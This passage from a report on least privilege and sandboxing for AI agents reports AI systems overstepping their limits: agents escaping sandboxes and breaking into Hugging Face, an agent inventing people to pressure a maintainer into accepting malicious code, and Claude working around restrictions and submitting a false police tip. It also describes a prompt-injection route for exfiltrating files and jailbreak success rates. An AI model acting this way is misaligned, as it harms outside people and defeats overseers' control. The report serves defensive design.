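3. The proxy checks that the placeholder belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and that no request has used it before.
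4. If so, the proxy swaps the placeholder for a short-lived real credential and forwards the request.
5. The placeholder expires when the request is complete.

The sandbox can therefore "use credentials, but it can't possess them". This would stop a thief from stealing the household's bank password and using it later from another country. It would not stop a wrong payment during the task, because the proxy would supply the credential for any payment within the approved operation.

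The data an agent reads can also contain secrets, such as a password somebody left in a document. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognisable secrets from a tool's results before the model reads them.

### Everything at an approved address

Network limits usually work through an allowlist of addresses that the agent may contact. Anthropic had put its own service on Cowork's allowlist because Cowork can't run without it. An outside researcher then showed that a malicious file could get Claude to send the user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The software that enforced the list allowed the transfer, as designed, because the destination was approved.

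Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, it learned from the incident to treat each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach at that address. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem because its licence covered a whole directory. If the household approves its bank's website so that the assistant can pay a plumber, it also approves the pages for taking out a loan and changing the account's address.

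Anthropic fixed the problem in Cowork by adding a proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token. Data can still go to Anthropic's service, but no longer to somebody else's account there. The proxy had to sit inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's when it reaches the server.

Microsoft similarly concluded that blocking unknown sites isn't enough. The agent needs GitHub, where programmers store and share code, but a thief could send stolen data there too. Microsoft's proxy therefore also checks which GitHub project a request concerns and what the request would do.

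Companies that buy the agent still have to check how it is set up. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* lists unrestricted internet access as the default and recommends tighter modes for serious use, but the August article describes outgoing traffic as blocked by default. Microsoft may have changed the default, or the two may describe different parts of the product. If a tighter mode blocks a source of evidence, the agent reports the failure and its investigation stays incomplete.

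### Hard limits and the model's own defences

AI companies also train the model itself to resist hostile instructions, and they run classifiers, which are models that look for dangerous actions. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, they succeeded 5–6% of the time. The higher figure is more relevant to an agent that reads a household's email, since anyone can send the household a hundred emails. Newer models may do better than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic doesn't expect such defences ever to be fully effective.

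Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which actions can go ahead without the user's approval. It catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

A sandbox should stop the assistant every time it tries to send a file to an address that isn't on the approved list. But it will never stop the assistant from deleting the wrong file in a folder where it's allowed to delete files, while a classifier might.

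OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a second agent that reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

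Without the reviewer, users would have faced 720 requests, and some would have switched to full access out of frustration. The sample doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer did well on separate tests with dangerous actions.

Microsoft's SRE Agent can read without approval, but a person must still approve every change, and it can't delete anything. Microsoft considers this safe but too blunt, because restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting one that customers depend on. It is building a guard that would assess each operation, its target and the evidence supporting the operation, partly because the agent once shut down a machine before finishing its safety checks.

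### When sandboxes fail

Hard limits can fail too, often because someone sets them up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company searched records of its recent internal tests for escapes. It found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it did find faulty settings that models had used. A faulty setting at an outside testing firm was more serious because it let Claude models into real computer systems without permission.

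A correctly configured sandbox can also contain a flaw that nobody knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had used such a flaw to escape a sandbox and break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both deliberately reduced their models' safeguards for these tests, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary product would escape, but they are a reason not to rely on one barrier. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one in its tests, and added software that watches for escape attempts and ends the run.

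Anthropic found that established isolation software held up in its products, while components it had written itself failed. This is a good reason to prefer software that has survived years of attacks, but such software doesn't guarantee security, since the flaw in OpenAI's case was in another company's product.

### Sandboxes and least privilege

Sandboxes put several of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles into practice. Blocking the network until someone approves an address is a fail-safe default, and a folder boundary limits the damage a program can do. Complete mediation, which requires checking every access, is harder to achieve because an agent often has several ways to do the same thing. Microsoft recently found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through another route that wasn't checked. Microsoft closed that gap, but every new tool could open another. Microsoft also says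 that administrators can add rules that override even a general ban, although the system records each case.

An agent shared by many people brings back the confused deputy problem, because a junior employee could ask it to do something that only an administrator may do. Microsoft sets the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking, and the agent never has more authority than that person, though it may have less. A user with the lowest role can watch the agent but not give it instructions.

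Most of the other limits stay the same from one task to the next. If a household gives Cowork access to a folder of bills, the assistant still has that access while it plans a holiday. Each of Microsoft's placeholders covers only a single call, but administrators still decide in advance which parts of a company's cloud the agent can work on.

In separate guidance from July 2026, Microsoft advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, a named owner and roles built around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket". The agent should get a fixed list of tools, and any extra permission should expire when the work is done. Microsoft also warns against judging each permission separately, because an agent with access to email, files and a code repository can combine them in ways nobody approved. Microsoft's guidance, like the AEPD's advice to set limits for each activity, suits a company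 better than a household.

When an assistant handles the plumber's invoice, a sandbox could keep it away from the user's photographs and other programs, but the job requires access to the mailbox and the bank account. The assistant reaches those through connectors, which are links to outside services, and Anthropic states that Cowork's boundary holds only until the user adds them. The mail service, the bank or a policy on the tool calls has to limit which messages the assistant can open and how much it can pay.

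### Sandboxes and purpose

A sandbox has even less to do with purpose limitation, because the software at its edge checks only things like addresses, file paths and tokens. Anthropic notes that after a hostile document has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. An auditor can't tell from that log why the data was sent, just as the auditor who sees a physician send an unclear X-ray to a private practice can't tell the physician's purpose.

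Microsoft recommends in its guidance that each agent's identity come with a statement of what the agent may do and for what purpose. The roles and tool lists turn the permitted actions into limits that software can enforce, but the purpose is only written down for people to read. It could still help a controller show why it set up the agent.

OpenAI's security team found that ordinary logs recorded what Codex had done but not why, so it also collects users' requests, the agent's tool calls and the decisions to approve them, to help explain its actions afterwards. When something looks suspicious, a second AI system reads these records and the team reviews its analysis. Codex leaves the text of requests out of its exported logs by default because the text may contain sensitive data, so an employer that wants better evidence of purpose has to store more of what its staff write.

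The sandbox also doesn't control what the company that runs the model does with the data it receives. Cowork needs a connection to Anthropic, so if the assistant reads a doctor's letter in a folder it can access, the text goes to Anthropic's servers even when every other address is blocked.

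## Do people keep permissions tight?

A sandbox is only as narrow as the folder and addresses somebody chose for it. Likewise, a user can approve task permissions without reading them, and a company can word purposes very broadly. Since at least 2011, researchers have studied how people make such choices, first with phone apps, then with company accounts and now with agents.

### Developers who ask for too much

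In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) checked whether Android apps requested only the permissions they needed. They wrote a program that worked out from an app's code which permissions it could use, and compared these with the ones it requested. About a third of 940 apps requested at least one permission they had no use for. Among the 795 apps whose code the program could analyse fully, 56% of those with unneeded permissions had only one, and 94% had four or fewer.

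Developers requested many unneeded permissions out of confusion. Google's documentation gave the required permissions for 78 of the system's functions, while Felt and colleagues found 1,259 functions that required a permission. Some developers copied wrong advice from message boards or forgot to remove a permission they had used for testing. Others requested the camera permission even though their app only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it.

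Android also gave developers a reason to request more permissions than they needed. It didn't automatically update an app if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer who might later want access to the contact list was better off requesting it from the start.

The program could do this because an app's code fixes what the app can do. A general-purpose agent gets its tasks from its user, so its code doesn't show which permissions it will need. A similar check could catch only obvious mismatches, such as the ChatGPT Gmail connector's permission to delete messages, which it never needed.

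### Users who don't look

In 2012, Android showed people a list of an app's permissions before they installed it, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users for *Android Permissions* (2012), and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app without telling them the study was about security. Four looked at the list, ten didn't know it existed, and three of the other ten said they used to look but had stopped. Android showed a list for about 90% of apps, so these three may have grown tired of it.

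Few people understood the list either. Of 302 respondents who answered three quiz questions about permissions, eight got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. But some mistakes mattered, such as misreading the permission to make phone calls, which Android listed under "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card (32%) as knew that it let the app make calls (35%).

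People who ignore such lists may still care what apps do. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded every use of a permission for a week, then showed them screenshots from moments when an app had requested something sensitive. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and the group as a whole would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests reviewed. For just over half of the requests they would have blocked, participants thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing, which is close to the test for least privilege.

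Android gave these users no way to refuse a single request, and three-quarters of all requests came when they had no sign that the app was running. Asking them every time would have been impractical, because apps obtained locations, text messages and other sensitive data about 213 times an hour per person. But if users are asked only the first time, someone who lets an app read the phone's location on the way to work also lets it do so at night. Similarly, someone who connects an agent to a mailbox to deal with a plumber's bill may not be thinking about the access it will have during next month's tasks.

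Later versions of Android let users refuse permissions one by one. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 permission decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries and regions made on their own phones over 30 days. Participants refused 16.7% of requests overall, 26.9% of those that surprised them and 12.2% of those they had expected. So people do use some judgement when a request is specific and comes while they are using the app.

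Users refused 7.1% of permission requests when the app gave an explanation and 15.4% when it didn't. Some explanations may have cleared up reasonable doubts. But Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many explanations stated the wrong purpose. A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any request, so explanations could lead an agent's users to grant more permissions without helping them judge which ones are justified.

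### Access that companies never withdraw

Companies employ staff to keep permissions narrow, but still grant far more than people and programs use. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities (accounts of people and programs) in its customers' cloud systems in 2023. These identities used 2% of the 51,000 permissions they had, and Microsoft considered half of the 51,000 high-risk. An earlier edition, the *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, put the share in use at 1%.

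Most permissions in business applications also go unused. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) examined 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions and found that the workers used 4% of those permissions over 90 days. Many of the unused permissions belonged to people who never opened the application. Cyera, which did the study with Oso, reports in *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and those who did used 17% of their permissions.

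These figures are hard to reconcile. If all workers held the same number of permissions, 17% of the permissions held by 4% of workers would be less than 1% of the total. The active workers must hold far more permissions than the others, or a few applications must be used much more than most.

The 17% figure is more useful because it excludes people who don't use the application. It still overstates how much of their access workers use, since reading one document counts as using the permission to read all of them. Workers opened only 9% of the data they could reach.

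People also tend to leave old access in place. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* shows that the share of users on Amazon's cloud service with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026.

All these companies sell security tools, so they benefit from alarming figures. Some unused permissions may also be necessary, such as a night-duty doctor's access to patients' files. But such cases can hardly explain why active workers don't use 83% of the permissions they hold. Oso and Cyera warn that an agent working through an employee's account gets all of that employee's unused access.

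### Approving what an agent asks

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of a coding agent's requests may be harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. More worryingly, Anthropic also observed that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

Experienced users let the agent act without asking permission about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. This is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, since a programmer who notices a bad change can usually undo it. It is less suitable for an agent with access to a mailbox or a bank account, which may already have read a doctor's letter or sent money by the time the user interrupts.

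Programmers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. One participant complained that without blanket approval "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

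About 77% of the respondents looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% were more willing to approve a request if it was only to read. This makes sense for someone worried about damage to their computer, but it is a poor rule for data minimisation, because an agent obtains unnecessary personal data by reading it.

About 62% of respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same of email or other personal information. The researchers recruited these volunteers through contacts and online forums, and people don't always act as they say they would. Refusing is also easier for programmers than for households, because a coding agent can usually work without email, while a household assistant needs it for tasks such as finding a plumber's bill.

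### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid many of these requests by deciding once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to do what the user asked, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying $12 of travel insurance, went beyond it.

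One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model let some actions through and asked the user about the rest. People in the third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the group decided | People | Questions per person | Time per person | Extra actions blocked |
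|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| A model chose what to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Set their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The people who set rules blocked the fewest extra actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Their difference from the group with the model was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

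Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which only postponed the decision until the assistant asked again. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. This group approved 67% of the extra actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action individually.

Some of that gap arose because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those questions, so more permissive people answered them. But the group's 40% in the table includes everything its "never" rules blocked, so this doesn't explain the weaker protection overall. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed the rules would already have caught anything dangerous. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much they blocked.

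The study has some weaknesses. The assistant had no real money or data to misuse, and Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random. Users may also have wanted some of the extra actions. Even in the group that approved everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a failure. But 12 of the same 34 let it read private messages it didn't need, which is harder to explain.

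### Why access grows

When a permission is missing, a task fails and somebody complains straight away, but an unnecessary permission may cause no trouble for years. Oso describes employees who get access to finish a project or run a report and keep it afterwards. Fines for letting staff see too much give organizations a reason to restrict access, but they are rare and arrive late.

Makers of personal agents have a commercial reason to encourage broad access. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in 2026, are more useful to people who connect more accounts. An assistant with access to a user's mailbox can find the plumber's bill. If it can also use their bank account and calendar, it can pay the bill and arrange the next visit. Each connection looks worthwhile when the user makes it, even if the combination is risky. A product that asked for new permission with every task would also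 seem clumsy compared with a rival that asked once.

The available controls don't help much. Michael and Roesner, cited by Salerno and colleagues, compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between approving many requests by hand and letting a language model decide, with little insight into its decisions.

In October 2026 the AEPD told users to set "clear limits" for AI agents, avoid giving them permanent authorisations, and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This advice covers domestic use, which the AEPD's February guidance left out. It is good advice, and amounts to asking for task-scoped permissions. But it expects households to do manually what companies with security departments mostly fail to do, and they can follow it only if the assistant offers permissions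 that expire.

### What has helped

Offering people a narrower option when they decide is the best-supported way to keep permissions tight. Android 10 gave users the option to share their location with an app only while they were using it. In Cao and colleagues' study, the roughly 11% of participants who had this version refused 17% of location requests, granted limited access for about 55% and granted unlimited access for about 28%. Participants with older versions refused 15% and had to give unlimited access whenever they agreed.

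Expiring permissions might work as well. Users told Cao and colleagues that they would have preferred a temporary permission in 24% of the cases where they granted a lasting one. Android 11 later added one-time access to the location, microphone and camera. An assistant could offer "this message only" or "for the next hour" alongside "always". Neither Yan nor Salerno and colleagues tested such a choice, so the evidence for agents is indirect.

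Asking users fewer questions can reduce their burden without losing much protection, if the right questions remain. In Yan's study, the model cut the questions from 18 to 10, and users blocked almost as many extra actions. But the model had sent all seven extra actions to the user, and a model that missed some would have done worse. A sandbox can also remove most of the questions, as Claude Code's did.

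Grouping permissions has a weaker record. Yan's four categories reduced the number of questions but were associated with the worst protection. Android's heading about services that cost money led people to misunderstand what they were granting. MiniScope also groups permissions, but its developers didn't test whether people understood the groups.

The "never" rules in Yan's study stopped all 31 extra actions they covered, but people chose "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules. Ten of those 16 concerned private information, so users may accept a strict limit there more readily than on spending or sending.

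Anthropic argues that administrators should set absolute limits where users lack the expertise to judge a request. An administrator can make one careful decision for thousands of people and doesn't have to answer a prompt every few seconds. But administrators also granted the unused permissions that Microsoft and Oso counted. Cyera found that around 5% of users of the customer database Salesforce had administrator rights in most companies, but nearly 30% did in some. Cyera recommends withdrawing whatever nobody uses. That should be safe for an employee who never opens an application, but a general-purpose agent's past use is a poor guide to what its next task will require.

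Households have no administrator to set permissions, so they depend on the maker's default settings. No single default will suit everyone. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2025 study of 203 American adults, asked what data an imagined future assistant could share with various apps. According to a summary of the results in *PrivacySIM* (2026), the same person would share their location with one app and not another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. A company could start its assistant with no access to private data and let users add one sender or folder at a time, but the assistant could then do very little on the first day.

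## How do agents use the access they are given?

Evidence from 2026 shows that many agents use access their task doesn't require, especially after something has gone wrong. If they left that access unused, granting it would do little harm. For example, a household can connect its whole bank account to an assistant without harm if the assistant only pays the bills the user asks it to pay.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the job needs

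Suppose a user asks an assistant when the plumber is coming. The assistant could find the answer with a tool that only reads the calendar or with one that searches the user's calendar, email and files together. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which kind of tool agents choose.

The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 scenarios from areas such as business, health care and databases. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools are narrow. The other three exceed what the task needs, such as by using administrator rights, skipping an approval step, or retrieving extra data. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient.

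In each of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the agent has five turns. Its first call to a narrow tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent can then retry that tool, try another narrow tool or switch to a powerful one. Yang and colleagues count the scenario as over-privileged tool use if the agent calls a powerful tool before it has tried every narrow tool.

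Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the 99 scenarios where the powerful tools exposed too much data, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B. These scenarios matter most for data minimisation, because an agent that retrieves a whole customer list to find one address has processed too much personal data even if it never uses the rest of the list.

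GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools much more often after narrow tools failed. It chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after one narrow tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way. Over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, even though its harmfulness score on a separate test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%. In the other model, over-privileged tool use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because the benchmark's tasks are harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse.

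Training models to prefer narrow tools worked better. The researchers showed them examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with narrow tools and penalised them for switching away too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use barely changed. Instructing models to follow least privilege also helped, but it helped less once tools began to fail.

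### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

An agent may not know which of its tools is the most powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager. A tool that makes the change through the normal personnel process is labelled "write, cost 3/10", while one that overwrites the database directly and skips the checks is labelled "administer, cost 8/10".

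They also found that the benchmark's measure makes agents look more careful than they are. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool once the agent has tried each narrow tool, even though every narrow tool works on the second call. Kimi K2.5 switched early to a powerful tool in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%. The figures were 5.7% and 16.0% for GPT-5.2, and 1.5% and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

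Labels reduced early switching to powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but often only delayed it. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. When also instructed to prefer minimal permissions and retry first, it called the first narrow tool again, and the call succeeded.

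The table shows how often five of the models completed the task without using any powerful tool:

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

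Claude's low figures have an unusual cause. It typically tried each narrow tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the failure. In a household, this might leave the plumber's bill unpaid until the user tells the assistant to try again. That is inconvenient, but less of a problem than an assistant that looks for a more powerful way to pay.

The content of the labels mattered. Labels giving each tool's response time did not reduce early switching on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they increased it by 12.1 points. On two small models, privilege labels kept most of their effect even when 30% of their values were random.

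With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3-8B switched early in 16.2% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% after the training by Yang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the model started at 56.6% in the first study and 64.9% in the second. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second, so the figures depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Even with the labels and the instruction, Qwen3-8B eventually used a powerful tool in 63.4% of scenarios.

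These experiments gave agents powerful tools that none of the tasks required and measured how often the agents used them. Least privilege would have withheld those tools. The results are therefore a reason not to rely on agents to restrain themselves, but they don't count against least privilege.

A general-purpose agent needs powerful tools for some tasks, but a failed call can look like evidence that it needs one. If an assistant reports that the normal tool failed and asks for administrator rights, it may need them, or it may only need to try again. The two small Qwen3 models that Parkinson and colleagues tested without tool failures used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. Software that grants permissions for each task could therefore avoid many unnecessary grants by requiring the agent to retry the normal tool first.

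### Making extra access expensive

Labels show an agent which tools are powerful, but give it no reason to avoid them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving agents a budget and deducting from it for extra access.

One example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. A common type of access token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools. Its next task might be to fix a bug, which requires changing code.

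Under the proposal, the assistant would start with a small amount of access and could get more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each grant of extra access would expire, and the assistant could give it up early. The assistant would have a budget that refills over time, and it would see how much of that budget each option would use before choosing one. A suggested scale counts reading as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. Software outside the model would enforce the budget, so the assistant could not simply ignore it.

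The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. One such combination is reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and being able to send or change something outside. If a fraction φ of the combination is already present, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). With one of the three elements, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the agent can't buy the third.

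The count does not go down when the agent gives up access, because what it read may still be in its context. An assistant that had read the mailbox could not pay the plumber's invoice in the same session, even after losing access to the mail, because the mailbox contains both untrusted text and sensitive data. The user would have to start a new session and give the assistant only the payee and the amount. This is less convenient than swapping one permission for another, but it keeps hostile emails out of the assistant's context when it can make payments.

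The paper is a proposal with no experimental results, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work. The experiment with labels suggests that agents respond to a visible price, but often by using the expensive tool later. A software-enforced budget might constrain them more, though it could also prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work.

### Internet access at the AI Security Institute

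An agent can also misuse access it was given for a good reason. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had been running a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The agents had open internet access so they could download the tools they needed.

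According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents used the access they were given to take 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Of the 19 actions, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent cases.

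AISI gives several reasons for caution in interpreting the incident. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. In some runs, an error in the task led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI also can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world. But the task errors don't explain every case, because some agents behaved this way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

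The incident mainly shows that AISI applied least privilege poorly. Downloading tools does not require permission to post messages or contact strangers. AISI could have put approved copies of the tools inside the test network, for example, and given the agents no outside connection. It already had finer network controls in all its other tests. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

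A list of approved websites might not have been enough, as Microsoft found with GitHub, because the network rule would also have had to distinguish downloading from posting. The sandbox worked, and no agent tried to break out of it, but it did not protect people on the internet because it allowed the connection.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it three days later. AISI then contained it within about an hour. AISI is adding finer network controls to these tests and will require a reason for each decision to grant internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and more checks that agents can solve the tasks as intended.

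Better models may not solve the problem of agents misusing their access. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In an October update on its security changes, OpenAI acknowledged that work remained.

### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Telling an agent what it may not do helps only if the agent stops at that limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did not stop. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages, and used a software flaw to run commands on a server.

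Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Similarly, a failed call in the tool tests often led an agent to use more power.

Anthropic found minimal real-world effects and considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier. It explained in September that four of those incidents arose from the faulty setting at an outside testing firm, where the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Nobody knew that the agents in those four incidents had a connection, whereas AISI had chosen to provide one.

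Claude got around the page-fetching limits through a route they did not cover, which was a failure of complete mediation. Paywalled data is a harder case for least privilege, because the website owner controls that restriction. A user can limit which websites an assistant visits, but can't list every fault on those sites that might let it get data it shouldn't have.

In the best-known case, Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the vague task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model opened a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police form to claim it might have information. The website marked the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them in October.

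Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A ban on forms would have prevented the false tip, but also much of what people do on websites, since searches and restaurant bookings often use forms. Because the same permission can serve a useful task or a harmful one, the problem lies in least privilege itself as well as in how Anthropic applied it. A rule could allow forms only on approved sites, but it would not suit a task on randomly selected pages.

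Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. According to a Korean-language summary by PyTorchKR (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Turning off internet access is a reasonable precaution in a test, but it is not an option for agents that need a connection to do their work, such as an assistant that pays bills.

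### Permissions that are narrow one by one

Microsoft's guidance warns that permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read a confidential file and send email can leak the file, which it couldn't do with either permission alone. A check that looks at each call separately may approve both the read and the email.

Least privilege covers part of this problem because it applies to the whole set of permissions a job needs. A reviewer who approves them one at a time applies it poorly. Task-scoped permissions make the whole set easier to review. In the earlier example, the assistant with 50 kinds of task had 102 standing permissions, which form 5,151 pairs. The four permissions for one task form only six pairs, which a person could consider, although a dangerous combination may also involve three or four permissions.

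Removing permissions doesn't help if the job requires a dangerous combination of them. An assistant that answers email has to read private messages and send replies, so removing either permission would prevent the task. Software can still check where the data goes, for example by labeling it.

Database researchers have also long known that combining data can reveal facts that no single source contains. Suppose a payroll database shows total salaries for groups but never an individual's salary. The total for all ten employees is £400,000, and the total for everyone except the manager is £330,000. Both totals are permitted, but subtracting one from the other reveals that the manager earns £70,000.

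An agent can infer private information from ordinary text. A user's calendar might show two unexplained lunchtime appointments, their email a train ticket to another city, and their contacts a recruiter's number. None of these proves much alone, but an agent that sees all three may conclude that the user is looking for a new job. Mentioning this in a message to the user's employer would be harmful.

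Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, or limits on what information an agent can combine, among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents' access. Database designers can limit this by checking each question against earlier ones or adding small random errors to the answers. These methods were developed for statistical questions about a fixed set of data and don't transfer directly to an agent that combines changing results from email, calendars and other tools.

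The review lists several possible remedies as directions for research, including labels on data, limits on the number of queries, purpose limitation, and human approval for risky conclusions. These remedies can conflict with what users want, since an assistant is useful partly because it combines information from several places. That ability can reveal a secret job search, but it also lets the assistant notice that the plumber's visit clashes with a school play.

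If a task requires the calendar, email and contacts, least privilege permits access to all three and does not restrict what the agent infers from them. Narrower access can still reduce the risk of unwanted inferences by giving the agent less to combine. For example, an agent that can search only one day's calendar and messages from a plumber would be unlikely to discover that the user is looking for a job, unless it remembered facts from earlier tasks.

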